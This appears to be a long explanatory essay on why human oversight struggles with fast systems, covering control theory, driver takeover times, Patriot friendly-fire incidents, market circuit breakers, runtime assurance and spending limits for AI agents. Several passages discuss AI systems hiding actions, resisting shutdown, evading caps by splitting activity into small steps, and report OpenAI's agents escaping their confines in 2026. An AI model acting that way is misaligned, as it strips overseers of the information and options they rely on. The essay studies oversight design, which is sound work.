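An overseer also needs enough information about the system. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, by Touchette and Lloyd, measures information and uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The paper proves that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it reduce uncertainty about the system's state by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system.

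Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example works like a lamp with a single button that turns it on if it is off, and off if it is on. Someone outside the room who doesn't know whether the lamp is on can't make sure it is off, because pressing the button might turn it on. One bit of information, whether the lamp is on, solves the problem. But if the lamp has a separate "off" button, the person doesn't need that information. Touchette and Lloyd point out that a controller can do without information if its action brings different starting states to the same end state. A command that reliably shuts down a computer, whatever it is doing, is one such action.

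Uncertainty about an unstable process keeps growing, so its overseer needs a steady supply of information. *Stabilizing a linear system using phone calls when time is information* (Khojasteh, Franceschetti and Ranade, 2018) summarises the data-rate theorem, which sets the minimum for one unstable quantity at one bit in the time the uncertainty takes to double. Suppose an operator knows a tank's temperature to within a range of 4°C, and that range grows to 8°C in ten minutes. Learning whether the temperature is in the upper or lower half of the range takes one bit and cuts the range back to 4°C.

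The operator therefore needs only one bit every ten minutes. Someone who can answer just one yes-or-no question a second takes in 600 bits in that time. In this example, delay limits the operator much more than information does. Extra readings could make the measurement more accurate, but any remaining error could still grow eightfold during a 30-minute delay.

The balance changes when there are many unstable quantities, because their information needs add up. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 AI agents, each of which can drift away from its task independently, with a doubling time of ten minutes. The overseers then need at least:

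10,000 bits ÷ 600 seconds = 17 bits per second

One person answering one question a second can't keep up. In principle 17 people could, but hiring them wouldn't shorten the delay before each answer. Aguirre's slow chief executive has both too much to follow and too long a delay.

Delay can also reduce how much information gets through. Khojasteh and colleagues consider a sensor that can only make a telephone ring, so the gaps between calls have to carry the message. Each call takes a random time to connect. If these delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare, the channel can carry enough information only if:

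average delay ≤ 1 ÷ (e × ρ)

For the tank, that is 5.3 minutes. The proof assumes exact measurements and no outside disturbances, so a real alarm that only rings would have to be faster.

The data-rate theorem gives the information needed to keep a process from running away, but precise control requires more. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the controller must receive information at least as fast as the uncertainty would start to grow if control stopped.

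One of their examples is a switch that flips at random. If it flips once an hour on average, keeping it in the right position for a share s of the time takes at least:

(2s − 1) × log₂(s ÷ (1 − s)) bits per hour

That is half a bit of information an hour for control 70% of the time, 6.5 bits for 99% and 10 bits for 99.9%. No finite amount is enough for 100%. So perfect control can be impossible even where nearly perfect control takes very little information.

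### Having enough different responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns what an overseer can do. Suppose that nine kinds of fault can occur in a factory, and the operator has three buttons. If different faults lead to different outcomes whenever the operator presses the same button, at least three outcomes remain possible:

9 faults ÷ 3 responses = 3 outcomes

If only one of those outcomes is acceptable, the operator can't guarantee it, and reacting faster won't help. The blackout in Spain involved this kind of shortage, because cutting off customers couldn't lower the voltage.

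An overseer can use a stop button without first identifying the fault if stopping is acceptable whatever the fault is. A stop button therefore suits a lawnmower better than a pacemaker, which a patient may need to stay alive. An overseer of AI agents can stop a batch of research tasks with little harm, but would have to think harder before stopping agents that run a hospital or a power grid.

### Whether these limits make advanced AI uncontrollable

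In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) cites Ashby's law, Touchette and Lloyd's theorem and impossibility results from many other fields to argue that people can't control a superintelligence. Another theorem, by Ashby and Roger Conant, holds that the simplest of the most successful regulators must contain a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people can't model a superintelligence, so they can't regulate one. He adds that a superintelligence would need a vast range of possible actions to cope with the real world, and that restricting that range would make it less able to cope.

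But a regulator doesn't need a model of everything inside the system. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room full of people without modelling their minds. An overseer could similarly keep an AI system within a spending limit without following its reasoning. The limit may fail if the system finds an unforeseen way around it, but the theorem doesn't show that such failures are inevitable.

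The limits on delay and information apply to an overseer who has to keep correcting an unstable process. An overseer who can change the process may be able to loosen or remove them. If the operator dilutes the chemicals so that the gap doubles every 100 minutes instead of every ten, the minimum amplification with a 30-minute delay is 1.23, and simple correction can work with delays of up to 144 minutes. If the tank returns to 80°C by itself, neither limit applies, just as a stick hanging from someone's hand needs no balancing. Leong and Doyle write that engineers who find such a limit unacceptable have to redesign the system.

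Yampolskiy quotes other researchers who make a similar point about AI. Stuart Russell, for example, writes that controlling a superintelligent machine from outer space would be hopeless, but that people aren't in that position because they design the machines themselves. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that it will help in practice. About 1% of the people at a leading machine-learning conference attended its safety workshop. Even if they were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI:

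(100 × 10) ÷ (100 × 10 + 9,900) = 9%

This argument treats the builder as a random conference attendee and assumes that people outside the workshop ignore safety. But a few companies build the leading models, and they employ safety researchers. A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI's agents still broke out of their confines in 2026, so wanting to build a controllable system isn't enough.

Yampolskiy's proof concerns complete control, with 100% certainty. In part of it, he considers an AI that is ordered to "Disobey!" and violates the order whether it obeys or not. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but if a self-driving car ignored this one, its owner would hardly have lost control of it. He also allows that people could trade some capability for control, and that the resulting system could be very useful and pose only a limited risk.

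Yampolskiy replies that partial safety isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. This is a stronger argument, but it is a judgment about acceptable risk and doesn't follow from the theorems. The possibility of an AI system resisting control is also more serious than anything in the tank example. A system that hid its actions would leave its overseers with less information, and one that kept them from slowing it or switching it off would take away their best options. Whether a system would do either depends on its goals and abilities, which these theorems don't describe.

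### How quickly drivers take over

Some cars drive themselves but can signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on these handovers, defines takeover time as the interval between that signal and the start of manual driving. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

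*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses 519 average takeover times from an earlier meta-analysis and lists 18 factors that influence them. These include the driver's age and mental load, the kind of alert, the urgency of the situation and what the driver was doing instead of driving.

A driver needs 2.7 seconds to take over from an automated car, more than ten times as long as pressing a button at an expected signal. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 75 metres in that time. The measurement ends when the driver starts to steer or brake, which may be before they fully understand the situation.

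The driver also needs to be asked promptly to take over. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg detected her early enough for the average driver to take over, but US accident investigators found that it gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. An earlier alert might have left the driver enough time to brake or swerve.

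### When people trust the machine too much

People may also fail to correct a machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Patriot, an American air defence system, shows how dangerous this can be.

The Patriot missile system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop"). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three crew members.

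The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, more than 20 times the average takeover time for a driver. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the UK government's summary of the accident, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which might have saved the aircraft.

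Automation bias was only part of the problem. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, lists several causes: the Tornado's device for identifying itself as friendly had failed, Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and its rules for opening fire didn't protect friendly aircraft whose device wasn't working.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to give people more control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they kept the launchers on standby so that officers could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the crews to make their launchers ready. The officer only wanted to prepare, but the units were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for a target that didn't exist and found the F-18. A person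 had made the decision to ready the launchers, but didn't know, or had forgotten, that it would lead to a launch.

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, warned about the Patriot missile system's automatic mode in 1992. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army became overconfident in Patriot and reduced its crews' training and experience. A general later asked Hawley how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

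The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, points out another difficulty. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. Its 60 or so units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose that they did so two million times, and that the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million observations:

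2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2 mistakes

A system this accurate would still be wrong in two of its 11 engagements (18%). Operators who learn from experience that the computer is almost always right about aircraft may not realise how often it is wrong when it selects one as a target.

Requiring human approval has drawbacks too. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and stopped eight of them and probably the ninth. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took over approval of each shot. Hawley writes that a missile attack often leaves too little time for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

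### More than 1,000 targets in a day

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November 2026, reports that the AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of that year's war with Iran. Palantir, an American company, makes Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. If one person had checked 1,000 targets one after another, each check could have lasted no more than:

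24 hours ÷ 1,000 = 86 seconds

One team checking every target in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each, long enough to read about 340 words. But 50 teams working at the same time would have had 72 minutes for each target, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war began. The pace of the strikes therefore doesn't show that human checks were superficial, though it does show how many people a force needs to check each target properly.

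On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and attributed the attack to the United States. Press reports say about 120 of the dead were children. The American military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

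The causes of the strike remain in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Other press reports, citing American officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer sees the strike as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare. An official investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

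David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, whose model Claude reportedly ran within Maven. He told reporters in June that people make such decisions, but he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in this one. Even if a person approved the strike, they may have accepted the recommendation without checking it carefully. Outdated intelligence could also have misled someone who had plenty of time and no AI system.

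The Yeshiva World reports that the American command responsible for the region has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. Software can check thousands of targets far faster than people can. But if the verifying system relies on the same old records as the first system, it may approve a mistake that a person could catch by noticing a playground in a recent photograph.

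## Limits that act without waiting for a person

People can control a fast system without checking every action if they decide in advance what it may do and leave a simple mechanism to enforce that decision. This kind of restriction is a pre-set limit, which takes effect without a human decision at the time. For example, an electrician works out how much current a home's wiring can safely carry, and years later the circuit breaker cuts off a short circuit within hundredths of a second.

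### How much damage a limit allows

A limit on how fast a system can act also limits the damage it can do before someone responds:

greatest loss = permitted actions per second × greatest loss per action × response delay in seconds

Knight Capital's faulty router made about 1,480 trades a second for 45 minutes in 2012, and each trade cost the firm $115 on average:

1,480 × $115 × 2,700 seconds = $460 million

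Reducing any of the three factors reduces the loss in proportion:

| What Knight might have done differently | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $460 million |
| Staff disconnect the router after one minute | $10 million |
| A rate limit allows only ten trades a second | $3.1 million |
| An automatic limit stops the router after one second | $170,000 |

The lower figures are rough because Knight lost the money on the positions it built up, and smaller positions would probably have been cheaper to exit. A firm that wants a guarantee in advance also needs the worst possible loss per action, which is harder to know than an average.

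A useful limit can be very simple. SEC investigators found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Such a control could have stopped the router as it sent out millions of orders for 212 customer requests, even if nobody knew the cause.

### Halting a whole market

American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts after October 1987, when share prices fell 22.6% in one day. Computers check the S&P 500 index every second. Under the current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

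These rules date from 2012, but they first halted trading in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread:

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the group consisted of the exchanges, FINRA (a body that oversees American brokers) and advisers from financial firms. The exchanges and FINRA had adopted the rules, so they were partly judging their own work. The index also fell further after each of the four halts, and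 nobody knows what it would have done without them.

The same events show how much time a human step adds. The stock exchanges' computers halted more than 9,000 securities automatically. CME, the futures exchange, halted trading by hand after staff heard the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that time.

Exchanges have found it hard to choose the right threshold for halting trading, and a limit can become too strict or too loose without anyone noticing. The first rule, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, which was then 12%. The exchanges later raised the threshold to 350 points, but the market had risen so much that this was only a 4.5% fall when the rule first halted trading, in October 1997. Most observers thought this was far too sensitive. The exchanges moved the first threshold to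 10%, but in the crash of May 2010 the index fell about 9% without triggering a market-wide halt, and they then lowered the threshold to 7%.

### When halts add to the disorder

After the 2010 crash, regulators also approved limits for individual shares. Each share may trade only within a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), more than 90% of episodes at the edge of the band end in less than five seconds.

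On 24 August 2015, American markets opened after sharp falls in Asia, and the limits for individual securities triggered many trading pauses. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. According to ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, some came within a minute of the opening or of the previous pause. ICI, a trade group for investment funds, thinks the limits worked as intended but that the exchanges' different rules for reopening may have made prices more erratic.

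The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. In two, the gap between buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size that morning. The third had two trading pauses, and between them the gap reached more than 250 times its average. A pause can make trading worse, because traders who can't see a current price for one security have trouble pricing others that depend on it. But the comparison doesn't prove that the pauses widened the gap, since a fund that is already trading badly is more likely to hit the limit that triggers a pause.

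The exchanges responded by changing their rules so that trading resumes only after an auction on the security's main exchange. If buyers and sellers can't agree on a price, the auction continues with a gradually wider price range. In March 2020, not every exchange used this method for funds after a market-wide halt. Funds on exchanges that did were less likely to hit their individual limits soon after reopening.

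The limits themselves also caused some pauses. The bands used to be twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day, and when they narrowed at 9:45, some shares reached the edge of their band without any change in price. In 2019, the SEC let the exchanges drop the wider bands. Past data suggested that this could quadruple the number of times shares reached their limits during those 15 minutes, but the exchanges expected traders to adapt.

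### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A halt might also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt, because people who expect trading to stop have a reason to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices swing more as the market approaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper also reports support for the model in market data.

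China's experience seems to fit. The country introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016. They took effect on two days in their first week, and the country then suspended them. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility and speculation.

Other studies found the opposite. In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders also tended to hold back just before the American halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group noted that the index never reached the 13% threshold on those days. This last point is weaker evidence, because it covers only four days and the magnet effect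 should be strongest just before a halt.

The design of the halt may explain the difference. In China, a fall of 5% paused trading and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day, so anyone who waited after the first halt risked being unable to sell. The interruptions Clapham studied were short, which gave sellers less reason to hurry. But the Chinese market differed in other ways, such as having many more individual investors.

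### Slowing the machines down

Another approach is to slow every participant a little. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives the exchange time to update its prices before a very fast trader can take advantage of an old one.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in 2015. They found that chances to profit from brief price differences between two closely related securities lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from a typical one hardly changed. Traders were spending heavily on speed just to beat each other to it. Under the economists' plan, an exchange would collect orders and match them all at a single price, perhaps every tenth of a second. A trader who is one millisecond faster than a rival then has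 an advantage only if news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval:

1 millisecond ÷ 100 milliseconds = 1% of the time

Neither delay gives a person time to step in. Pressing a button in response to an expected signal takes a person about 660 times as long as IEX's delay and more than twice as long as the interval between auctions. These measures change how machines compete with one another, and any gain for human control is indirect.

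Delays can also have side effects. Johnson (2017), a physicist who also led the study of crashes shorter than 1.5 seconds, warned in *To slow, or not to slow?* that nobody knew how IEX's delay would affect the wider market. In his example, from half a second of trading in one stock, three batches of late price reports each arrived a few milliseconds before the price suddenly changed. Trading programs may have mistaken the old trades for a new burst of activity. So short a sample can't show that the reports caused the changes, and these delays were accidental, while IEX's is deliberate.

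### A simple controller that can take over

Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, can't safely stop. Engineers can instead use a method called runtime assurance. A complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether the system is getting close to a safety boundary. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simple backup whose behaviour the engineers have verified, so they don't need to verify the complex controller.

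Suppose that an AI system drives a warehouse robot at 2 metres a second near the edge of a loading dock. The robot can slow down by 1 metre a second every second, and the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to apply the brakes. It needs this much room to stop:

2 × 0.1 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2.2 metres

If the monitor takes over at least 2.2 metres from the edge, the robot won't fall, no matter why the AI drove it there. A person who needed 2.7 seconds, the average time for a driver to take over from an automated car, would have to start taking over 7.4 metres away. So a fast backup also lets the robot safely use more of the floor.

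The American F-16 fighter has carried a system of this kind since 2014. Its computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. Engineers designed it to wait until the last moment so that it wouldn't interfere with pilots flying low on purpose. A pilot can also override it.

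In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio to recover, but the student couldn't respond. The F-16's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

This is good evidence that automatic protection can work where a person would be too late. But conditions were unusually favourable because the F-16's engineers knew how the aircraft flies, had a map of the ground and could define the danger exactly. An AI agent with access to a company's network has no comparable map of everything that might cause harm.

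### Limits for AI agents

Some harms from AI agents are nevertheless easy to measure, and the same bound applies to them. Suppose that a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to $200 at a time and at most ten times an hour, and that nobody looks at the payments for 12 hours overnight:

10 × $200 × 12 = $24,000

A spending cap of $5,000 a night would limit the night's loss to $5,000, however late the staff arrive. If 100 copies of the agent each had their own cap, together they could lose $500,000, so the cap should apply to the account they share.

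Narrow permissions limit the damage a single action can do. An agent that only has to read a database doesn't need the ability to delete it. Delays are useful before steps that nobody can undo. If a system holds every deletion for 24 hours and staff check the list each morning, they can easily cancel a mistaken one. The delay has to be longer than the time staff need to notice a problem and respond, so here it must last hours rather than microseconds.

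A company can vary these limits with the risk. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) suggests letting AI act alone on routine tasks such as data entry, supervising it on moderately risky ones, and leaving the final decision to people on the most dangerous. This saves human attention for the decisions where it matters most. It doesn't help with dangerous decisions that allow no time for approval, such as those Patriot crews face under missile attack.

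Developers can also have one AI system monitor another, which may keep up with its speed but can share its blind spots.

All these limits have to be somewhere the agent can't change them. A spending cap at the bank is harder for the agent to remove than an instruction in its own settings. OpenAI's agents broke out of their confines in 2026, so developers can't assume a software barrier will hold against a system that is good at hacking.

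### Harm within the limits, competition and dependence

The bound is of little use when one permitted action can do unlimited damage. For example, an agent may need only one message to reveal a password. A capable system could also evade the limits by spreading its activity over many small steps that each look normal. A spending cap limits only money, and people can set limits only on harms they have thought of. In Spain's 2025 blackout, the power grid's fast automatic protection was designed for a different problem from the one that occurred.

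Competition also discourages automatic limits, because checks take time. Before 2010, some American brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges without automatic checks, which avoided a tiny delay. A broker that added checks when its competitors didn't risked losing business. The SEC solved this by requiring every broker to use them. It could do so because all the orders went to exchanges it regulated, whereas AI agents act through many services in many countries. Banks and cloud providers could still enforce some limits on everyone who uses their services.

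Stopping a system also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. A 15-minute trading halt does less harm than 15 minutes without a hospital's computers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that people could gradually lose influence by delegating more and more, without any single disaster. They add that the loss would be permanent only if people had no realistic way to reverse it. So it matters whether an organisation keeps a simpler service to switch to, as runtime assurance does.

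Organisations also have to practise the switch. American exchanges test their market-wide halts four times a year. While preparing a test in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20% fall, and they fixed this before the rule was needed.

### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that a mathematical limit rules out perfect containment. They suppose that someone has written a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people, then derive a contradiction:

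1. Take any program and its input, and suppose nobody knows whether it will ever finish.
2. Write a new program that first runs the old one in isolation. If the old one finishes, the new program does something harmful.
3. The new program is therefore harmful if the old one finishes, and harmless if it runs forever.
4. By checking the new program for harm, the checker would reveal whether the old one finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

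*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves Rice's theorem in a similar way. The theorem extends the result beyond harm to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

The proof is correct, but it applies to a checker that must be right about every possible program. People can still prove things about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop, to illustrate the difficulty. No general method can identify them all. When the paper appeared, researchers couldn't tell whether about 40 programs with only five internal states would ever stop. In 2024, a group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled every remaining case of that size with a computer-checked proof.

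Alfonseca and colleagues require a checker to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A checker can meet the first requirement if it gives up the second and rejects every program it can't prove safe. It will then reject some harmless programs, perhaps including very useful ones.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the impossibility result and conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, instead of trying to verify a finished system. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a filter that checks each output and replaces an unacceptable one with a safe default. This works for any model that always finishes its calculation. But a model that runs repeatedly as an agent may never stop, and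 filtering single outputs guarantees nothing about the whole series. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

If a program is always forced to stop, someone could in principle try every input to find out whether it ever produces an unacceptable output. In practice there are far too many inputs to try. An input of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The filter avoids this problem by checking only the outputs that occur. But someone still has to define which outputs are unacceptable, which is easy for a rule against payments above $200 and very hard for one against "harm to people".

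Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, such as train scheduling software, but think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. That claim about usefulness may be true, but it doesn't follow from their proof, and it doesn't affect limits that work without predicting the program's behaviour. A bank can refuse a payment above $200 whatever program requests it, and whether or not that program would ever finish.

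### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include safety components in electricity and water supply.

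A stop button is useful only if people have time to decide to press it, and Spain's grid operators had only seconds. Companies can also use automatic limits under the Act, which allows them to build oversight measures into the system and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. But the Act's general rule on human oversight sets no maximum response time or limit on how fast a system may act.

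Britain's recent proposal is less specific. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could cover systems that respond in milliseconds only if negotiators count limits set in advance as human control, because people can't approve each action at that speed.

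Weapons negotiators have faced the same difficulty since the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Liu and Xu write that the idea has wide support but no agreed definition. One definition they cite requires people to have enough time to make an informed choice, which would exclude approval by someone with only a second or two to decide.

Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule has required brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed pre-set financial limits or look like errors or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them. This lets people take their time choosing and reviewing the limits, while software blocks orders faster than a person could.

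Knight Capital was already subject to this rule when its router failed, and became the first firm that the SEC (2013) penalised under it. A year earlier, Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.
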